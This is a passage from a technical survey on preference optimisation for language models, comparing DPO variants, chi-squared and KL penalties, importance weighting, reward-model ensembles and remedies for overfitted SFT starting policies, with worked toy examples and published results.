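Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty in RL only made the policy settle earlier on the same gold-reward curve. In DPO, $\beta$ also changes how strongly each pair affects the policy update, and the best value is hard to predict. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models with different values of $\beta$ on 64,000 preference pairs. The length-corrected scores come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own.

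| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate text |

The usual regularisation strength, $\beta = 0.1$, was too high for both models, but the best value was only twice one that did damage. At $\beta = 0.005$, Mistral gave the preferred response the higher probability in 70% of held-out pairs, up from 61% at 0.01, yet its answers got worse. The team traced the instability to a small group of tokens whose probabilities changed enormously under weak regularisation. The probability of the token that ends a response fell the most, so answers grew longer. A penalty on the whole response doesn't prevent such extreme changes at single tokens.

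These models are now old, and the particular values of $\beta$ matter less than the results of a second experiment. The team kept the starting policy but replaced the reference with a stronger model. Mistral-7B's score rose to 20.25 with a later Mistral model as its reference, but only to 15.37 with the much stronger Llama-3-70B. Tulu-2-7B, which is built on Llama 2, scored highest with Llama-3-70B, at 11.17, and fell below its pre-DPO score with the later Mistral model, at 7.85. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps if it is similar enough to the model being trained.

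For an overfitted starting policy, this suggests using a related but less overfitted model as the reference, such as an earlier checkpoint. The evidence is indirect, because neither starting model was deliberately overfitted. Much of the gain in the best result may also have come from copying the reference. The later Mistral model scored 20.55 by itself, almost the same as the model trained with it as the reference. The best $\beta$ with that reference was 1, a hundred times the best value when Mistral-7B was its own reference, and such a strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference.

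Dropping the reference entirely worked less well. The team tested this by using the policy's own log probability as the implicit reward, which amounts to replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. Mistral then reached 12.84 at best, and its answers averaged 745 tokens, compared with 359 for the best DPO run. HyPO instead ignores the reference only on pairs that the reference ranks wrongly.

### Why KL divergence can be too weak

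Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred costs only about 0.08 nats of KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\big(\pi(y \mid x) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

charges about 100 for the same change. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this is the right kind of severity, because chi-squared divergence measures how far a learned reward can be trusted away from its training data.

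Their argument rests on a short inequality. Let $e(y)$ be the reward model's error on response $y$, and $\varepsilon$ its root-mean-square error over the reference policy's responses. The average size of the error over the new policy's responses is then

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,|e(y)| \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{C}, \qquad C = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = 1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

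by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. $C$ is the same coverage measure that Aminian and colleagues use. A penalty on it is therefore a penalty on the reward error that the policy might be exploiting. KL divergence has no such direct link to the error.

Huang and colleagues turn this into χPO, a one-line change to DPO. It replaces DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log z$, with $\beta\,(z + \log z)$, where $z$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, and clips the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. The extra $z$ corresponds to adding half the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. They keep the KL term because a pure chi-squared penalty can make a response's probability exactly zero, and then the algebra that removes the reward model from DPO fails.

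The change matters most for responses that the reward favours strongly. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the exact solution under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. The combined penalty limits this factor to roughly $1 + R/\beta$. For $R = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the two limits are about 500 million and 21.

Their main example shows the benefit of this. The reference policy gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two other responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have a probability of 1 in 200. The remaining probability is on a worthless response. With 100 labelled pairs, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears, and the learner then has to guess which of the two is good.

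If the guess is wrong, the exact solution for a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ gives the worthless rare response 60% of the time. The decent response falls from 50% to 40%, even though the labels covered it well, and the average reward is 0.20, below the reference's 0.255. With the combined penalty and the same $\beta$, the decent response rises to 93%, the rare response gets 3%, and the average reward is 0.47. A stronger KL penalty alone helps, but even the best $\beta$, about 0.22, gives a reward of only 0.42. Huang and colleagues prove that in a slightly larger version of the example, with two prompts, no $\beta$ lets DPO improve at a rate comparable to the combined penalty's as the number of labels grows.

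### The coverage guarantee and the experiments

Their general result concerns every policy that one might hope to match. With $n$ labelled pairs, χPO falls short of a given policy by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

times a factor that depends on the range of rewards and the size of the model class, if $\beta$ suits that policy. DPO's comparable bound depends on the worst coverage of any policy in the class, including policies that nobody would want. The reference itself has $C = 1$, so with enough data χPO should end up at most slightly worse than where it started.

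The guarantee requires that the pairs come from the reference policy, the model class contain the exact solution, and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The paper proves that no algorithm can have such a guarantee for general preferences, which may form cycles. The best $\beta$ depends on $C$ and on the true rewards, and the paper leaves open how to choose it from the data.

They tested the method with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives win rates judged by GPT-4o, averaged over three runs.

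| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With ordinary settings the two methods perform about equally. χPO does better when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak, and at $\beta = 0.005$ it still produces a usable model while the other method does not. χPO also stayed much closer to the reference in KL divergence. It still lost eight points between two and four epochs at $\beta = 0.05$, so it reduces overoptimisation but does not eliminate it. The paper describes χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of $\beta$, but the published win rates cover only a tenfold range.

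### When the chi-squared anchor is overfitted

The reference in those runs was an ordinary SFT model. With an overfitted reference, the same severe penalty discourages the policy from recovering good responses that SFT has suppressed. For example, suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The broad reference gives them probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the concentrated one gives them (0.98, 0.015, 0.005). The policy (0.2785, 0.3785, 0.3430) has a KL divergence of 0.30 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 0.78 from the broad reference. From the concentrated reference, the same policy has divergences of 2.32 nats and about 32. Overfitting has made the KL divergence 8 times as large and the chi-squared divergence 41 times as large.

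At a fixed $\beta$, the policy therefore hardly moves. With $\beta = 1$ and the concentrated reference, the exact solution for the KL penalty raises the average reward from 0.025 to 0.108, whereas the solution for the combined penalty raises it only to 0.045. The guarantee also weakens. For this target, $C$ is 1.78 under the broad reference and 33.2 under the concentrated one, so the same accuracy requires about 19 times as many labels.

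But a developer can lower $\beta$, and this is much safer with the combined penalty. The table again includes response D, which has a probability of 0.001 under both references, a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 4. Each row uses the $\beta$ that would give an average reward of 1.06 without D.

| Reference | Penalty | β | Probability of D | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | KL | 1 | 2.5% | 1.04 |
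| Broad | KL and chi-squared | 0.42 | 0.7% | 1.06 |
| Concentrated | KL | 0.37 | 96% | 0.05 |
| Concentrated | KL and chi-squared | 0.030 | 13% | 1.05 |

With the concentrated reference, the combined penalty holds D to 13% and barely affects the true reward, because the multiplier on a response's probability grows in proportion to $1/\beta$ instead of exponentially. This stronger penalty also keeps the policy closer to an overfitted reference, so at a customary $\beta$ the policy might appear not to learn. In this example, though, a developer can safely lower $\beta$ only with the combined penalty. These are exact solutions for a toy case, and a real run with such a small $\beta$ might be unstable for other reasons.

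Chi-squared divergence from the reference measures how far to trust the reward only if the reference generated the comparisons. If the pairs came from the broad policy but the concentrated one is the reference, the data cover the target well, with $C = 1.78$, but the penalty corresponds to $C = 33.2$. Using a broad reference with pairs from an overfitted starting policy is more dangerous, because the penalty is then mild where the labels are scarcest. On this argument, the best anchor for a chi-squared penalty is the policy that generated the comparisons, which may be neither the starting policy nor the usual reference.

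### An added supervised loss

Another common safeguard adds an imitation term to DPO. Liu, Lu and colleagues, in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, call the result regularised preference optimisation (RPO). Its loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{RPO}} = L_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{base}}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is a baseline distribution of responses and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. The extra term is ordinary SFT loss, which acts as a forward KL penalty and so discourages the policy from giving up responses that the baseline produces.

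In the theory behind it, an imaginary adversary picks a reward model that fits the comparisons well but scores the policy's responses as low as possible relative to the baseline's. A policy that does well against this adversary can't depend on high rewards that the data don't support. The authors prove that this scheme is sample-efficient under partial coverage and show that it is equivalent to the simple loss above. They report that it outperforms DPO baselines in language-model experiments.

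Huang and colleagues object to how the loss is derived from the scheme. In the original version, the policy chooses first and the adversary responds. The simple loss comes from letting the adversary choose first, which gives the same answer if the set of reward models is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The set of neural networks with a fixed architecture is not convex.

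Their example with two rare responses shows how the protection can then disappear. When the data contain neither response, one candidate policy favours the first and another favours the second. Both imitate the reference equally well, so the supervised term can't distinguish them, and the learner may still choose the wrong one. They prove that the final policy then falls short of the decent response by a fixed amount if $\beta$ is small. If $\beta$ is larger, the shortfall shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of labels. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to neural networks in general, though in an ordinary run the extra loss can still stop the preferred responses from losing probability.

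The formula suggests that a supervised loss on the original demonstrations would mainly hold the overfitting in place rather than deepen it, though this is an inference. Suppose the demonstrations for a prompt contain only A, and SFT has already raised A's probability to 0.98. For a softmax over single responses, the supervised term pushes A's logit up in proportion to $1 - 0.98 = 0.02$, so it can deepen the overfitting only slightly. Once preference training has lowered A's probability to 0.28, the push is proportional to 0.72. The push back towards A would therefore be strongest when the policy had begun to recover.

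The result depends on which responses the term imitates. If they come from $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the overfitted policy, the term's average gradient is zero at the start and grows as training moves the policy away. In the move to (0.2785, 0.3785, 0.3430), the forward divergence rises from 0.27 nats with the broad baseline to 1.16 with the concentrated one. This fourfold increase is smaller than under either of the other penalties, because the forward divergence penalises moving probability away from A but barely penalises moving it to C. If the term instead imitates the preferred responses in new comparisons, and some of these are C, it would help to restore the probability that C lost during SFT.

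### Importance weighting of offline losses

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, locate the weakness in how DPO approximates its KL penalty. Let $\rho$ be the log ratio of policy to reference for the preferred response, minus the same log ratio for the rejected one. Near $\rho = 0$, the DPO loss is approximately

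$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$$

The linear term rewards a larger gap between the two responses, and the squared term limits it. When the pairs come from the current policy, the gradient of the squared term is proportional to that of the KL divergence. With a fixed dataset, this holds only at the start of training. In a small example with four possible responses, the two gradients pointed in increasingly different directions as $\beta$ fell, and eventually in opposing directions.

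Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by

$$w = \min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},\; \epsilon\right)$$

Without the cap $\epsilon$, the weights would make pairs from the reference count as if the current policy had produced them. The cap stops a few pairs from dominating the gradient. (The published formula has a maximum in place of the minimum, but the text describes a cap.)

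IS-DPO was tested by training Llama-3.2-3B for two epochs on Reddit summaries, with a gold reward model as the judge. At $\beta = 0.01$, DPO, RPO and a version of DPO that penalises length all peaked after 30% to 40% of the data, then declined as their KL divergence kept growing. χPO and IS-DPO avoided this, and IS-DPO's KL divergence levelled off at about 30 nats. DPO lowers the probability of both responses in many pairs, so IS-DPO's importance weights shrink during training and more and more pairs stop influencing it. In effect, the method stops early without needing a validation set. At $\beta = 0.1$, IS-DPO moved further from the reference than the other methods and got better results, so it doesn't simply act as a stronger penalty.

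Another test compared the methods after one epoch at $\beta = 0.05$. The first two columns give win rates on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, the third gives the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, and the last gives a score out of ten.

| Method | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| RPO | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
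| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

At these ordinary settings, neither RPO nor χPO clearly beat plain DPO, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' results. The judges also disagreed in places. Length-penalised DPO beat plain DPO by two points according to the reward model but lost by 13 according to GPT-4, so small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better.

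An overfitted reference makes the weights much less effective. Suppose the policy now gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2785, 0.3785 and 0.3430. A pair comparing A with C should have a weight of 1.6 if the data came from the broad reference and 19.5 if they came from the concentrated one. Nguyen and colleagues got their best results with a cap of about 2.7, which would leave the first weight unchanged but reduce the second from 19.5 to about 2.7. Weighting also cannot supply comparisons involving C if the data contain none.

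If the starting policy is overfitted but the reference is broad, the importance weights are wrong in a different way. A pair comparing A with C starts with a weight of 0.08 because the policy has almost stopped producing C, whereas ordinary DPO would give that pair full weight. Like on-policy sampling, importance weighting gives little influence to responses the policy has suppressed, so it would probably slow recovery from an overfitted start. The weights also assume that the reference generated the pairs, but public preference datasets usually contain responses from other models.

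### Support in the reward model's data

Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) instead uses the reward model's training data as its anchor. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that a reward model is reliable on responses like those it was trained on, regardless of how close they are to the starting policy. They also train the reward model to predict the next token in its own training data. This gives a distribution $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$, and a token counts as supported if its probability under that distribution is above 0.0001.

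PPO relies on an estimate of the final reward that will follow from each token. BSPO changes this estimate to

$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{the usual estimate} & \text{if } \pi_{\mathrm{data}}(a \mid s) > 0.0001 \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the prompt and the tokens so far, $a$ is the next token, and $Q_{\min}$ is a value below anything a normal response would earn. The policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens but can rearrange its probability freely among supported ones. In the idealised version, with support meaning any probability above zero, the authors prove that training improves steadily until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

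To check whether support predicts reliability, they paired each response from RL runs with one from the initial model and measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model. In one run, the two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs without unsupported tokens and 58.1% of pairs with them, a gap of 18 points. Two repeats gave gaps of 9 and 16 points. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so part of the gap could be because the policy had had longer to exploit the proxy.

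The main experiments used three proxy reward models, of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The gold reward kept rising under BSPO with all three, while most of the other methods overoptimised. Runs with different KL coefficients began to overoptimise at smaller KL divergences than BSPO reached without overoptimising. BSPO therefore seems to achieve a higher gold reward at the same divergence, rather than avoiding overoptimisation by staying closer to the initial model. With GPT-4o as the judge, the final BSPO policy beat the initial model 61.5% of the time, compared with 46.8% for plain PPO.

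BSPO should tolerate an overfitted starting policy well if the reward model's data are broad, because it doesn't penalise departures from the starting policy. But the standard implementation can include a KL penalty, which would anchor training to the starting policy again. BSPO also tolerates overfitting fairly well when the overfitted policy generated the comparisons. If each response in the toy case were a single token, C would have a probability of 0.005 in such data, fifty times the threshold, so the policy could raise that probability without penalty.

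That tolerance also means that D, with a probability of 0.001, is supported, so BSPO would do nothing about its inflated reward. A threshold can exclude responses that are absent from the reward model's training data, but not ones that appear there twice and are still scored wrongly. The next-token predictor could also overfit the comparisons and mark reasonable tokens as unsupported, although Dai and colleagues did not test this.

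### Reward-model ensembles

Ensembles correct the reward without using any distance. Training uses either the lowest of several models' scores or

$$R(x,y) = \bar R(x,y) - \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_i\, R_i(x,y)$$

where $\bar R$ is the average score and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for disagreement. If four models score D at 4.2, 4.0, 3.8 and 0.5, the lowest score is 0.5 and the penalised average with $\lambda = 1$ is 0.8. Both are well below C's reward of 2, so the policy no longer prefers D.

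How well an ensemble of reward models protects against overoptimisation depends on the models making different mistakes. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles greatly reduced the KL penalty needed, but Dai and colleagues still saw overoptimisation with ensembles of four. The models in those ensembles had the same training data and differed only in random seed, and models trained that way can all overrate the same unfamiliar response.

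An overfitted policy affects an ensemble only through the comparisons it generates. If D appears in two pairs out of a thousand, every member learns from the same two labels. Having few comparisons can also lower the scores used for good responses. With only ten comparisons of C, the best response, the members might score it at 3.0, 2.2, 1.8 and 1.0, and training on the lowest score would then give C no more reward than B.

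## Repairing, resetting or moving the starting policy

Better sampling and penalties can compensate for an overfitted starting policy. A developer who still has earlier checkpoints can often change the policy itself by ending SFT sooner, using a different supervised loss, repairing the weights or returning to an earlier model. Another option is to keep the starting policy and update the reference policy during training.

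### Choosing when to stop

The simplest remedy is to save several SFT checkpoints and choose among them using a measure other than their test scores. Kang and colleagues found that held-out loss and pass@64 predict the result of RL, and they suggest using held-out loss to discard candidates. If one checkpoint has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another, it probably isn't worth an RL run. The choice is harder when the checkpoint with the higher loss also has the higher score.

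Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, relied on pass@k and response length instead. They taught a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to run code while solving maths problems, then started RL from checkpoints taken after 1, 8 and 16 epochs of SFT. The runs from epochs 1 and 16 both collapsed. After one epoch the model called the tool often but badly, and RL reinforced this behaviour. After 16 epochs it solved more problems at the first attempt than after 8, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen epoch 16 over epoch 8.

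The team attributes the later collapse to overfitting to the teacher model's responses. The software that generates responses and the software that trains on them should assign the same probabilities to the same tokens, but the team found that the mismatch was about five times as large for the 16-epoch model as for the 8-epoch one. Part of the failure may therefore be numerical, and a different RL implementation might have worked better. Their RL also collapsed when it made four updates per batch of responses instead of one, so the checkpoint wasn't the only factor.

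### Supervised losses that limit drift

*Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* also reports that the best-scoring checkpoint is often not the best starting point for RL, and attributes this to excessive drift from the base model. It proposes a modified supervised loss and reports better results after RL than with existing forms of SFT.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (August 2025) limits drift by borrowing the clipping rule from PPO. For each token $y_t$ in a demonstration, training maximises

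$$\min\big(u_t,\; 1+\epsilon\big), \qquad u_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is a recent copy of the policy. With $\epsilon = 0.28$, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability is 28% above its value in the copy. Every few steps, training replaces the copy with the current policy and the token can rise again.

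A token with a probability of 0.02 therefore needs about 13 replacements to reach 0.5. A token at 0.8 never reaches the limit, because 1.28 times 0.8 is more than 1. The clip slows the learning of unfamiliar tokens, but it doesn't directly stop the policy from becoming certain of familiar ones. Because the copy keeps moving, the clip limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far. When the team kept the copy fixed, a Qwen model's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose only from 11.3% to 13.0%. It reached 22.5% when they replaced the copy every four steps.

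Over about ten epochs, entropy fell much more smoothly than under ordinary SFT. The table gives scores before and after the next stage of training.

| Model and next stage | Test | Ordinary SFT | Proximal SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | Maths average | 48.0 → 52.4 | 47.0 → 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL | Maths average | 36.8 → 40.5 | 35.9 → 41.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 → 17.0 | 11.8 → 23.3 |
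| Qwen3-4B, DPO | Arena-Hard | 17.9 → 26.5 | 11.4 → 36.4 |

In maths, proximal SFT scored about a point lower than ordinary SFT before RL and about a point higher after it. On tests outside maths, its lead after RL was larger, at 4 points for Qwen and 9 for Llama. About two thirds of that lead comes from a single instruction-following test, where ordinary SFT had already caused most of the loss in score before RL began.

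The DPO result matters more for preference optimisation. The team trained Qwen3-4B on the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, then ran DPO on the preference pairs. Doubling the length of proximal SFT raised the Arena-Hard score before DPO from 11.4 to 17.4, but lowered the score after DPO from 36.4 to 30.2. More supervised training therefore made the next stage worse even with the clip, whereas DPO benefited from longer SFT in the experiments on finding security flaws. The team didn't try a shorter run of ordinary SFT, so some of proximal SFT's advantage may come from gentler training rather than from the clip. They also didn't measure KL divergence, and a policy that gains 25 points from DPO may well have moved further from its starting point than one that gains 9.

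### Supervised losses that prepare for RL

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, start from a different diagnosis. Demonstrations usually come from another model, and they often continue in ways that the model in training would never choose. During RL it will rarely visit those continuations, so learning the steps that lead into them is mostly wasted. Their method, PEAR, multiplies the loss on token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens by

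$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the model that wrote the demonstration and $\gamma = 0.999$. The product runs over the tokens that come after $t$. If 50 tokens follow, and the model in training finds each of them 5% less likely than the author did, the weight is 0.07. If it finds each 5% more likely, the weight is about 11. Products like this can explode over long responses, so the method also caps the individual ratios and the final weight.

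After one epoch of SFT and the same RL with GRPO, PEAR raised average maths accuracy over ordinary SFT from 28% to 33% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, from 39% to 43% for Qwen3-4B and from 35% to 41% for Qwen3-8B. A fourth model, which had already learned reasoning from DeepSeek's outputs, went from 14% to 39%. Much of that last difference is probably because ordinary SFT had gone badly, since it left the model solving about 1% of AIME problems after RL. A simpler version of PEAR that weights each token only by its own ratio did worse than ordinary SFT on three of the four model sizes tested. PEAR also beat proximal SFT on maths and logic puzzles.

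These gains don't always appear before RL, when PEAR can score below ordinary SFT. Zhang and colleagues compared many supervised losses on logic puzzles and found that their rankings changed greatly between the evaluations before and after RL. For Qwen3-1.7B, a loss that trained only on tokens to which the model already assigned high probability gave the best score before RL and the worst after it. That fits the idea that SFT can raise accuracy by making the model more confident in ways that RL later needs to undo.

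PEAR needs the demonstration author's token probabilities, which a closed model may not provide and a human can't. On logic puzzles, using Qwen3-32B's probabilities instead gave about the same first-attempt accuracy. The larger limitation for this topic is that the experiments used only one epoch of training on 100,000 responses, so they didn't test overfitting through repetition. They support PEAR as preparation for RL, but its value over ten or thirty epochs is unknown.

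Another loss, DFT, has had such a test. DFT multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, so a token with probability 0.02 counts for very little. When Liu and colleagues trained with it for 32 epochs in their comparison of moderate and excessive SFT, the average score after RL was 15.2, hardly better than the 14.9 from ordinary SFT. This is consistent with *PriFT* (2026), which found that DFT gave a stronger model than ordinary SFT before RL, but that model improved less during RL. The paper's own method, which uses the pretrained model's probabilities to guide SFT, averaged 47.7% after RL with Qwen3-8B, about 5 points above the better of DFT and ordinary SFT.

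*Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* traces the loss of earlier knowledge mainly to demonstration tokens to which the base model assigns low probability, and proximal SFT limits the updates from the same tokens. But the model also learns new things from those tokens, so ignoring them entirely would preserve its variety at the expense of most of what the demonstrations could teach it.

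### Repairing an over-trained model

All these losses have to be in place before SFT begins. Rejuvenation, which Liu and colleagues published in June 2026, works on a model that has already had too much. It first averages the weights of the over-trained model with those of the base model it came from:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{fused}} = \alpha\, \theta_{\mathrm{over}} + (1-\alpha)\, \theta_{\mathrm{base}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

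Averaging the base and SFT weights halves each change SFT made but keeps its direction. If the logits change in proportion to the weights, this also averages the logits. Suppose the base model gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and SFT moved them to 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. The averaged model then gives 0.90, 0.08 and 0.03, which makes C, the best response, about five times as likely as it was after SFT. At a KL divergence of 0.30 nats, preference optimisation could then raise the average reward by 0.42, compared with 0.26 from the concentrated SFT policy and 0.56 from the broad base policy.

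The next step is to look for the neurons responsible for the overconfidence. Using a small set of prompts and responses, the method compares the two original models' entropy at each token and selects the positions where the entropy differs most. These were mostly logical connectives rather than facts or calculations. At each position, the method estimates how much every neuron adds to the logit of the next token and marks the top 1%. It then resets the marked neurons to their base-model weights. The estimates are approximate, and Liu and colleagues use them only to rank the neurons.

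They applied this to their 4-billion-parameter model after 32 epochs of SFT, then ran the same RL and benchmarks as before. The table gives average scores.

| Starting policy | Before RL | After RL | Maths after RL | General after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs of SFT | 9.1 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| 32 epochs, no repair | 10.0 | 14.9 | 17.5 | 12.2 |
| 32 epochs, averaging only | not reported | 17.0 | 19.3 | 14.8 |
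| 32 epochs, averaging and reset | 5.4 | 17.5 | 19.7 | 15.3 |

Averaging alone recovered the whole overall loss. It also worked for any $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.55, with final scores of 16.6 to 17.0.

The case for resetting neurons is much weaker. Nearly all of the extra half point comes from ARC-Challenge, where the score rose from 22.7% to 26.2%, roughly the level of guessing. Marking 2% of neurons instead of 1% gave 17.3, but marking 0.5% gave 16.7 and marking 4% gave 15.6, both below the score from averaging alone. A gain this small could easily be noise, especially since the paper reports no repeated RL runs. In maths, the repaired model remained slightly behind the one that had stopped at two epochs.

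With the customer-service model, Qwen3-8B, the repair raised the overall average from 52.5 to 53.9, about the same as moderate SFT. Scores rose from 70.3% to 77.0% on retail tasks but fell from 19.9% to 17.5% on airline tasks. This experiment used no KL penalty and the maths experiment used a very small one, so the benefit must have come almost entirely from a better starting policy rather than a better reference.

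The repair roughly halved the model's score before RL, from 10.0 to 5.4. RL more than made up for the loss, because a program could check every answer and the model could sample new ones until it relearned what it had lost. Offline DPO has neither advantage. If the repaired model can no longer finish an answer properly, a fixed set of preference pairs might not restore that ability. Nobody has tested the method with DPO or with a learned reward.

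Rejuvenation takes a few minutes on one GPU, far less than repeating SFT, but it requires the base model's weights, which a developer who starts from someone else's fine-tuned model may not have. Rejuvenation can also help models that aren't badly over-trained. Applied to the two-epoch model, it raised the overall score after RL from 17.0 to 17.6 but lowered the maths score from 20.0 to 18.9, which suggests that it partly trades skill at the trained task for breadth.

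### Going back to the SFT model

If a policy goes wrong after SFT, one can discard it and restart from the SFT model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi compared this with other options in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy in four rounds. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs, and a new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model learned from the labels. The policy then trained against the proxy for 6,000 PPO steps. Most settings had eight random seeds, and one had four.

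After the first round, the policy could restart from the SFT model, continue from where the last round ended, or start from a weighted average of the last round's first and final weights. The KL penalty coefficient was only 0.0001, so the penalty did little to limit overoptimisation. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model exceeded about 200 nats.

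Restarting from the SFT model was the most robust choice. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, and by the fourth round the gold reward stayed positive even at large divergences. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this failure to recover to low entropy after such long optimisation. Averaged starts improved steadily but didn't catch up with restarts, and the seeds that had overoptimised most didn't recover. Averaged starts did better with a 160-million-parameter proxy, probably because the policies they inherited had overoptimised less.

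The comparisons collected from the failed policy remain useful after a restart, because the next reward model can learn from them which responses the previous one overrated. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results of any setting. However, a restart discards whatever the policy had genuinely learned, so that training has to be repeated.

The bad starting policies in this experiment had overfitted a reward model, and restarting from the SFT model fixed the problem. If the SFT model has itself overfitted its demonstrations, restarting from it brings that overfitting back. The equivalent reset would be to an earlier SFT checkpoint, or part of the way to the base model as in Rejuvenation. Both kinds of overfitted policy have low entropy, so an overfitted SFT model would plausibly also be hard to repair by continuing to train it. But the experiment can't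 establish that, because its bad starting policies had also learned to exploit a reward model, which SFT doesn't cause.

Wolf and colleagues also had to be careful about how they measured distances. Policies that continued from an earlier round, or from an average, were penalised only for moving away from that round's start, but their KL divergence from the SFT model was already large when the round began.

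### Moving the reference during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, move the reference on purpose. Their method, trust-region DPO, leaves the DPO loss unchanged and updates the reference in one of two ways. A hard update copies the current policy into the reference every $\tau$ steps. A soft update blends the two after every step:

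$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\, \theta + (1-\alpha)\, \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

The update rates that worked best in the experiments are fast. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the original reference makes up 1% of the blend after five steps, and the reference trails the policy by about one step. The implicit rewards therefore stay near zero, and the weight on every pair stays close to one half.

They update the reference because the DPO loss is almost flat for pairs the policy already separates well. If the preferred response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's by 4, DPO gives the pair a weight of only 0.018. If both responses have been losing probability, such a small gradient is unlikely to reverse the preferred response's decline. Updating the reference resets the weight to one half. In a toy problem run with 100 random seeds, ordinary DPO moved probability onto responses absent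 from the data, while updating the reference reduced their probability.

This is hard to reconcile with the squeezing effect. Renewing the weight also renews the downward push on rejected responses that are already unlikely, which should move still more probability onto the policy's most likely response. If the starting policy is overconfident, renewing the weight could help or harm.

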